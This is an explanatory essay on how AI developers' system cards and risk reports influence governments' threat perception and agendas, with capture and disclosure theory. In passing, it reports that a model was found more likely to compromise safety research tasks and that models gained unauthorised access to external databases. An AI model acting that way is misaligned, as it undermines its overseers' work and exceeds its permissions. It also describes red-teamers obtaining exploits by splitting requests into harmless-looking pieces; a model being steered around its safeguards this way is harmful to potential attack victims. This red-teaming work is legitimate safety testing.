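# How AI Developers' Own Safety Documents Shape What Governments Fear and Act On

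## What system cards and risk reports are and how they reach government

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish their own accounts of how dangerous those models are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, release a long technical document with each major model. Officials in several governments read these documents, partly because they have few other sources. The developer holds the model, the test results and the records of how its own staff use it. Developers also have a commercial stake in what officials conclude. People who work on AI policy therefore disagree about whether the documents determine how governments frame their deliberations, and whether they replace independent assessment or prompt more of it.

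### Three kinds of document

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities and risks, the tests run on it and its safeguards. "Model card" is the older name. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which abilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must take extra measures. A risk report is a periodic assessment of how much risk a developer's models pose, with supporting evidence.

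Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains how the company's framework, system cards and risk reports fit together. Anthropic tests each new model against the thresholds in its framework, then uses the system card to describe how the model changes the overall assessment in the latest risk report. The risk report covers all the company's models at a given date, including some it has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the position on 15 July. In its chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend), Anthropic sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, gives evidence for each and lists the limitations. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says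 the report is 186 pages long and that a new edition appears every three to six months.

Companies use different names for these documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google prefers model cards and Microsoft issues "transparency notes", while many of Meta's 22 system cards explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see.

### A system card from 2026, part by part

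The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos, which has fewer blocks in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

| Part | What it covers | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Training data, legal compliance, testing policy | No tests |
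| 2. Catastrophic risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated AI research | Mostly Anthropic; outside experts scored weapons scenarios, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed research ability |
| 3. Cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws; safeguards against misuse | Anthropic tested the abilities; Anthropic and three outside firms attacked the safeguards |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias | Anthropic |
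| 5. Agentic safety | Misuse of a model that acts on a computer; hidden instructions planted in what it reads | Anthropic, with some external attack testing |
| 6. Alignment | Deception, overstepping of permissions, evasion of oversight | Mostly Anthropic; an outside tester reported one incident |
| 7. Model welfare | The model's apparent preferences and distress | Anthropic |
| 8. Capabilities | Coding, science, professional work | Mostly Anthropic, in part on tests that others wrote |

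The weapons tests in part 2 show how Anthropic uses test results to judge a model's risk. Under its framework, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon of either kind. Experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. On two automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having CB-1 abilities and judged, with "some uncertainty", that it fell short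 of CB-2.

No single score is enough to decide such a question. Anthropic announced the successor model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and summed up the method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz also agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 and called most such decisions good.

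METR's findings appear in its own words. It had ten business days of access and ran the model on three tests, but it relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's executive summary accurately describes these findings as consistent with the company's own assessment of low risk, but an official who reads only the summary may think METR's check was more thorough than it was.

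Outside testers did more of the work themselves in the cyber chapter. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and also using a second, less capable model.

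All of this is external evaluation, meaning testing or review by people outside the developer, whoever chooses or pays them. Independent assessment is a stricter term, for work in which the developer does not control the choice of evaluator, the questions, or what the evaluator publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The developer's control varies from one review to the next. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, Anthropic could redact non-public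 information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.

### From model cards to legal duties

System cards grew out of a proposal that circulated in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019. In it, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, suggested that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a page or two on its purpose, its limits and how well it works for different groups of people. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk lies in the whole chain of data, model and product. OpenAI then used the format to report on dangerous abilities. Its GPT-4 system card of March 2023 described how outside experts had tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, among other things.

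Safety frameworks followed, with Anthropic publishing its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the February 2025 summit in Paris and to name the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. The risk report is the newest of the three types of document. Anthropic withheld some passages of its *2025 pilot risk report* from the public, but showed them to METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

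California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, and must report serious safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

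The European Union relies more on developers submitting documents to regulators. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them one way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the EU AI Office its framework and a model report on the risks and tests for each new model. The Code calls for public summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Anthropic keeps one document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for both California and the EU, and its thresholds appear beside those of the Responsible Scaling Policy throughout the September card. The laws call for much the same documents that developers were already writing, and they use some of the developers' categories.

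### Who reads them in government

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest powers of these readers. It receives the submissions and can demand more documents or evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models, often before release, but has no authority to block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, does similar work under voluntary agreements with developers.

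Cyber agencies and financial supervisors also read these documents, but they do not regulate AI developers. Cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warn companies and public bodies about new methods of attack, and the American agency can order federal civilian departments to fix a flaw. Financial supervisors such as the Bank of England can make banks strengthen their defences. Legislators can regulate developers by passing new laws, and they can summon executives to explain a document in public, but few have staff who could rerun a test. Technical skill and legal power mostly belong to different offices, so a supervisor or legislator who wants to know whether a system card is accurate has to ask someone else, and the developer is often the easiest to ask.

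### How the documents reach them

Publication is the most open route. Anyone can read the public version, but it may leave out what matters most for a given question. Anthropic bases its finding about automated research partly on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own work, and it removed many of those measures from the public August report. The text can also change after officials have read it. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on three days in the month of its release, correcting scores on a health benchmark and adding caveats about what its alignment tests can establish. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and a day later corrected its account of what an outside group, Eleos AI Research, had found.

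Before release, developers privately show government bodies their results or lend them the model. A developer may then print a government body's findings in its own card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes one case. The UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Simula says Anthropic reported this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

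Some laws, such as those in California and the EU, require developers to submit safety documents to a government office that has a duty to receive them. These submissions sometimes include material that the public never sees.

Many officials will first learn of a document through press coverage, which shortens it and often makes it sound more alarming. The headline of Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) came from a passage about certain computer-use tests, in which Claude models had supported efforts toward such crimes "in small ways". Further down, Axios reported that Anthropic considered the risk it had assessed low but not negligible. Press coverage can also understate the hazards. SiliconANGLE described the August report's "Threat Model 2" as covering smaller hazards, whereas Anthropic uses that label for new chemical and biological weapons and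 for automated research that could upset the global balance of power.

### What a document might set

Threat perception is what officials believe could go wrong, how badly and how soon. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems officials take up and in what terms, not over what they decide. The term comes from research on the news media. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw reported that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, had ranked the issues of the 1968 presidential campaign much as the news media did. A developer sets a government's agenda if officials take up a danger it described, even if they then impose a restriction it opposed.

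A safety document might set four things, and a government could accept one while rejecting the others.

The first is when officials turn their attention to a problem. Developers can influence this timing because they choose when to release a model, and the system card comes out with it.

The September card has a chapter on the model's own welfare but none on lost jobs or electricity use. An official who used its table of contents as a list of risks would start with weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment.

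A document can also supply the scale on which officials judge a model's danger and the point at which they worry. These scales differ by company. On 1 September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, and on 3 September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its framework. An official cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the scales.

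Finally, system cards and risk reports describe both the dangers and the developers' own remedies, such as filters that block certain requests, monitoring, and limiting access to vetted users. A legislator might copy those remedies or prefer one that no developer has offered, such as licensing.

The first kind of influence is the hardest to establish. Developers release a card together with the model it describes, so a government that acts the following week may be responding to the document, to the model's real abilities, or to an attack already carried out with it. Influence on wording is much easier to trace when a statute or official warning repeats one company's category or cut-off even though other definitions were available.

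## The view that developers' documents steer governments

Some researchers and politicians believe that governments that rely on developers' safety documents let the developers choose what governments worry about. The developer decides which dangers to test for, how to score the results, which scores count as alarming and how much to publish. Officials without tests of their own then base their debates on those choices. This could happen even if the developers are honest and the officials conscientious.

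Scholars discuss this worry as regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that both results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. The kind most relevant to safety documents is information capture, in which a regulator relies so heavily on the industry for information to make decisions that the industry's account prevails. Wei and colleagues divide the tactics behind it into agenda-setting, "information management" (withholding or selecting facts) and "information overload" (sending officials more than they can absorb).

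### Evidence from interviews and news reports

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to learn which tactics companies were using. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, information management in 9, and information overload in only 1.

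Much of what the experts described as agenda-setting had little to do with safety documents. For example, companies told politicians that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. A closer example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Wei and colleagues cite as a case of self-governance. They report a concern among experts that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Experts also complained that companies choose the measures of safety, which can be poor proxies for the harm and draw attention away from jobs and inequality. One compared debating technical details with developers to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics better than any critic and can always produce more of them. One example of information management was how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

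These interviews record what informed outsiders believed, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. No interviewee traced a government decision to a particular document. The interviews also took place before any of the governments concerned had begun to enforce rules on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

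In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in press coverage. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months, and the team listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Team members then coded 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from stories on the subject that the experts had already collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

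The study found 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. Influence over knowledge and public debate appeared in 55 articles. Arguments that companies and officials used to justify resisting rules appeared in 49. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). In eight articles, officials had adopted the industry's framing and there was also an appeal to competitiveness. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the Paris summit.

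None of the 27 mechanisms covers safety documents as such, though a safety document could fit some of the definitions. "Undermining risks" means hiding or minimising harms, "ethics washing" means posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, and "hyping technologies" means promoting abilities without evidence for them. Deciding whether an article contains any of these mechanisms takes a lot of judgement. Two people coded each article. Before discussing their answers, they agreed completely on 21 articles and had no label in common on 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation.

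The most common arguments in the sample also fit poorly with system cards, since 200 pages on weapons and cyberattacks do little to support a company's complaints about red tape. Together, the two studies give fair evidence that companies influence the debate over AI rules, but much weaker evidence that they do so through safety documents. A better test would examine whether one document influenced one decision, which the events of 2026 make possible.

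### Too much material and too few staff

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner uses US pollution rules to argue that a company can dominate a regulator that is trying hard to resist it. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposes a rule, the law requires it to consider everything anyone submits, however long or obscure. Companies have little reason to be brief, and several court rulings encourage them to submit too much. Agency staff struggle to keep up. Environmental groups would normally pick out the important points and challenge weak claims, but many run out of money or expertise and drop out. The agency then faces a single well-prepared party that can also threaten to sue, and some of that party's preferences are likely to reach the final rule.

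Wagner calls the cause "filter failure". Appeal courts limit the length of briefs, and trial judges can exclude evidence that would waste time, but rulemaking has no such filter. In older theories of capture, companies won officials over with money or promises of jobs. In Wagner's theory, capture can happen even when officials are not weak and companies are not manipulating anyone.

Safety documents partly fit this account. A small advocacy group would struggle to check one long system card, let alone one for every major release by every developer. But the legal setting is different, because US agencies have no general duty to consider a document that a company has merely published. Officials who follow AI also often have too little information, because developers withhold what the officials most want to see. Wagner lists secrecy among the obstacles that drive outsiders away, but writes mostly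 about excess information. Either can lead a regulator to depend on what the industry tells it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested Wagner's idea on AI policy. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies, and extracted the sources each one cited. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. Instead, business comments contained less evidence than others of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. But their data exclude private briefings and reports attached to comments, and a system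 card could reach an agency by either route.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) try to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on members of the US Congress who already agree with them, which would be a waste if they aimed to buy votes or change minds. They argue that influencing policy takes work, and that legislators care about several issues but have too little time and too few staff to pursue them all. Lobbyists give their allies research, political intelligence and labour, so the allies can do more on an issue they already want to work on. In economic terms, the lobbyist relaxes the legislator's budget constraint without changing the legislator's preferences.

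A safety document could work in the same way. A legislator might worry equally about engineered viruses and lost jobs. Anthropic's September system card has a threshold and test results on viruses that the legislator can quote, but no chapter on jobs. A bill on viruses therefore takes less work, and the legislator may finish it first while still worrying equally about both. If many legislators do the same, the agenda shifts. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, arguing that current priorities in AI safety rest on company-led initiatives and technical papers, and that the loss of human skills and addiction to AI products have received too little attention as a result.

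Hall and Deardorff's theory fits legislators better than regulators, who have less freedom to choose their issues. It also applies to anyone who can supply useful work. Hall and Deardorff note that think tanks and public-interest groups get considerable access to Congress without campaign money to offer. If a trade union had the money to produce comparable evidence, it could make the bill on jobs easier to write.

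### How a truthful test can steer

Even an official who has unlimited time and no false beliefs can be steered. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) demonstrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who must report the full result of an investigation to a judge but can choose what to investigate. The same numbers apply if the prosecutor is a developer and the judge is a regulator.

Suppose that 30% of new models are safe, and that a regulator allows a release when a model is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without any test, the regulator blocks every model, because 30% is too low. With a test that always reveals the truth, it releases the 30 safe models in every 100. The developer wants as many releases as possible, so it chooses a test that passes every safe model and three in seven of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 dangerous ones.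 Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that a model which passes is safe:

P(safe | pass) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50

That just meets the regulator's standard, so it releases all 60.

| Test | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Total released | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
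| The developer's choice | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

The developer has reported every result honestly. The regulator knows how the test works and why the developer chose it, and cannot do better by ignoring the result. But the test does not improve the regulator's accuracy. With the test, the regulator decides correctly on 70 models in 100, the same as it would by blocking every model without testing any.

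A stricter standard reduces the developer's advantage. If the regulator required a 75% chance of safety, the developer could get at most 10 dangerous models through, for 40 releases in total. At 90%, the total would fall to about 33.

Real developers have more freedom than the one in this example. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide or distort a result once it is known, whereas a developer can run several tests and decide afterwards which to emphasise. Real regulators may also have more options, since a government institute can run a more accurate test of its own and identify some of the dangerous models that passed the developer's test. The example shows that a developer could choose its tests this way, but it is not evidence that any particular developer did.

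The choice of a test or cut-off matters even when all the figures are correct. An official who adopts Anthropic's 0.80 cut-off for its virology tasks accepts the company's judgement about how much ability should cause concern, and accurate scores do not make that judgement right.

### Two opposite complaints

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's original example, the prosecutor wants a conviction, so the same arithmetic would apply to a developer that wanted to alarm officials. Critics disagree about whether developers push officials toward alarm or reassurance.

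Many think that developers play down danger to avoid rules. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies' influence would lead to weak regulation or none. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want laws that codify their existing practices, since they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up. A safety framework is a convenient draft for such a law. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's related argument that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

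A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence, found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks and that many of the measures in them were voluntary. It cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. The update also found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to their possible real-world effects. An official who reads a framework as a description of what a company does may therefore be too reassured.

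Developers can answer this complaint by pointing to their own documents. A company that only wanted to avoid rules would have little reason to publish judgements like Anthropic's on weapons or OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra. In an October 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also urged the industry to be open about its work and to take the public's worries seriously, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

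These admissions weaken the charge that developers hide danger altogether, but a developer can admit a large danger and still omit an awkward detail. Such frankness may even make readers more willing to believe the reassuring parts of a document. Only outside checks can establish whether they should believe a particular claim.

Clark's essay, which described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", provoked the opposite complaint. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. Sacks had left the post by August 2026 but was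 still making the accusation, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Sacks's argument draws on George Stigler's 1971 theory that established companies can benefit from strict rules, such as licensing, that keep new competitors out. If so, a market leader might publish frightening accounts of its own products to create demand for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a version that does not require companies to plan this. It argues that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from perceived technological threats may expose it to regulatory capture, especially in industries that change quickly, where resources are concentrated in a few firms and companies know far more than their regulators.

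Critics of "hype" also suspect exaggeration, but they see the motive as attention. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors as well as officials. When the evidence is thin, such a claim would meet Birhane and colleagues' definition of hype.

The interviews by Wei and colleagues give little support to the idea that developers want rules to keep rivals out. Only three experts discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One doubted that developers were pursuing this, because they had yet to make AI a commercial success. The expert said this in early 2024, and it may no longer hold. Another thought that rules would add little to the barrier that billion-dollar training runs already create. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, since companies make them when it suits their interests.

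Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply addressed the political charge but not whether the company exaggerates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that question more directly when he listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the company's aims, in a statement quoted by Market Briefs. Stating that aim does not show that Anthropic meets it. However, Anthropic could also gain from a true warning, so a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that it did. Sacks was responding to an essay and to Anthropic's position on legislation, and did not dispute a particular test result.

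Both complaints can be right if they concern different parts of the same document. A developer might exaggerate how close its model is to designing a new weapon and understate how easily people can get round its filters. Both errors would help the developer sell the model as powerful and well protected, and an official who corrected for only one would still misjudge the risk.

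## The view that developers' documents inform governments and invite checking

Supporters of self-reporting think officials are better off with the documents than without them, though they agree that developers have a stake in what governments conclude. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so a government that never saw it would know less about the dangers and learn of them later. A published claim also gives outsiders something to test.

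### What governments would otherwise miss

Without developers' reports, officials depend largely on records of harm that has already happened. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give the example of the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports of harm that AI systems had caused in use but did not cover near misses or foreseeable dangers. A developer's tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it, and government specialists could respond with further tests or new rules. Kolt and colleagues add that regulators without good information have often reacted late. For example, early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were on staff, so the case for reporting comes partly from inside the industry.

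Outsiders know least about the models that companies use internally to write code, run research and produce training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists facts that only the developer can supply, such as how long these models work without human direction and what share of their changes to the training process an expert reviews. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies which facts developers must report. Developers sometimes volunteer such facts, and the paper notes that Anthropic described a leap in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it.

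### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and annual outside audits of the most powerful models. He then asked three experts to advise on a different approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published their advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written mainly by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025).

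Their argument starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out useless or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI ability may leave society unprepared or make any remedy impossible.

Bommasani and colleagues propose to ease the dilemma with rules that produce evidence. Developers would publish more about their models' risks and safeguards, outside researchers would have legal protection to test the models, and companies and users would report incidents. Governments could then decide on stricter rules with more evidence. Bommasani and colleagues call this "trust but verify" because it draws on developers' knowledge of their own technology while letting others check their claims.

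The case for disclosure is that developers have "the most holistic information" about what their models can do. Much of this information already exists for internal use, so sharing it should add little burden. Governments need it to buy AI systems and enforce the law as well as to write new rules. Yet companies were sharing little of it. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 large developers an average score of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about safeguards.

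The case for verification comes partly from the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly encouraged doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company described these projections as uncertain or speculative. Both industries had evidence that governments needed, and officials had no reliable way to check the companies' public statements against it. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they also think developers understand their products too poorly to be the only source of evidence. Outside testers are more numerous and more varied, and those without commercial ties to a developer can be franker.

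The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, used developers' documents to show how quickly the dangers were growing. It quoted Anthropic's statement that its next model had a "substantial probability" of needing stricter safeguards, and OpenAI's that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. It also cited Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Supporters of disclosure can say that it worked here, since companies published unwelcome facts and the state's advisers used them. Critics can reply that the advisers also organised this evidence by the companies' own categories. The report did not cover jobs or the environmental effects of data centres, although Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to their understanding of the governor's request.

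Singer, Ziosi and their co-writers apply the same argument to SB 53 in Carnegie's November 2026 report. They present the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and call it a "critical first step". Some of the risks were already real by then, as models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The writers want California to strengthen outside evaluation, which its laws still leave largely optional. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the required disclosures and don't have to undergo an audit. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that on 18 November California proposed independent monitors for AI companies and emergency shutdowns.

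Two contributors to the Carnegie report now work for AI companies. Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026 (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*), and Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. A third contributor, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. The Carnegie report discloses these moves and states that all three finished their work on it before changing jobs. Readers may still be wary of advice to trust developers' expertise when some of the advisers later join developers. But the California Report came out more than a year before Cuéllar's appointment, and both reports call for more outside checking than the law required at the time.

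### Why a developer might reveal bad news

Economists have a theory of why companies might disclose even unflattering facts when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it separately in 1981. In their models, sellers know the quality of their goods and can stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers draw conclusions from silence.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers and officials. Suppose the risks of developers' models are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each developer knows its own model's risk and can either prove it or say nothing. Officials assume that a silent developer's model has the average risk of all silent developers' models, and every developer wants to look as safe as possible.

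If nobody discloses, officials assume a risk of 5 for everyone. A developer with a risk of 3 would look safer by publishing, and so would all the others below 5. Once they have published, the silent developers have risks between 5 and 10, so officials now assume 7.5. A developer at 6 was content to pass for a 5, but it does not want to pass for a 7.5, so it publishes too. The process continues:

| Round | Risk that officials assume for silence | Developers who then disclose | Share still silent |
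|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Below 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 to 7.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 8.75 | 7.5 to 8.75 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.375 | 8.75 to 9.375 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 9.99 | 9.98 to 9.99 | 0.1% |

After *n* rounds, only 1 developer in 2ⁿ is still silent. In the end, only a developer with a risk of exactly 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, so officials know every developer's risk. The rounds need not actually take place, because developers who can foresee this reasoning will disclose at once.

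This result is much better for officials than the one in the persuasion example, where the developer chose a test that let dangerous models through. The results differ because the developer in that example controls what anyone finds out, while here it already has the evidence and can only show or hide it.

### Where the theory breaks down for AI

Full disclosure depends on conditions that AI developers and their readers often do not meet.

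The process in the table starts only if developers can prove their claims. If a developer with a risk of 8 can claim a 4 and nobody can tell, a claim of 4 proves nothing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) begins with an investor who looks at a company's audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and a demonstration of its technology. A system card usually contains something like the forecast and the demonstration, but no audit. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, some of which depend on private data or on experts' opinions. Results are also difficult to compare. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that leading companies had no standard methods and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

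Readers must also know that the developer has the evidence. Otherwise, silence might mean that it found something bad or that it never looked. Suppose half of all developers have run no test, and their risks are also spread evenly from 0 to 10. The process then stops at a risk of about 5.9. Out of 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have no evidence, and their average risk is 5. About 21 others are silent because their evidence shows a risk above 5.9, and their average is about 7.9. Together, the silent developers average about 5.9, so none of the 21 would look safer by publishing.

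This condition holds best for weapons and cyberattacks, because the large developers' safety frameworks commit them to testing for those dangers, and less well for other dangers. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing with safeguards indicates what an ordinary user could do with the model, and testing without them indicates what an attacker could do after getting past them. When one result is missing, readers cannot tell whether the company withheld it or never ran the test. A developer that fears the result can skip the test and then truthfully say it has no result to publish.

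The theory also assumes that readers can interpret disclosures and will be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal it or stay silent. Players with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If officials went on assuming a risk of 5 for every silent developer, the riskier half would never publish. Officials who deal with AI also get little feedback that might correct them, because a misjudged risk of catastrophe may not become apparent for years.

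Disclosure must also have no drawbacks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues write that details of computing use could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, and that details of safeguards could help attackers evade them. If publishing harmed a developer as much as appearing one point riskier, every developer with a risk above 8 would stay silent. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

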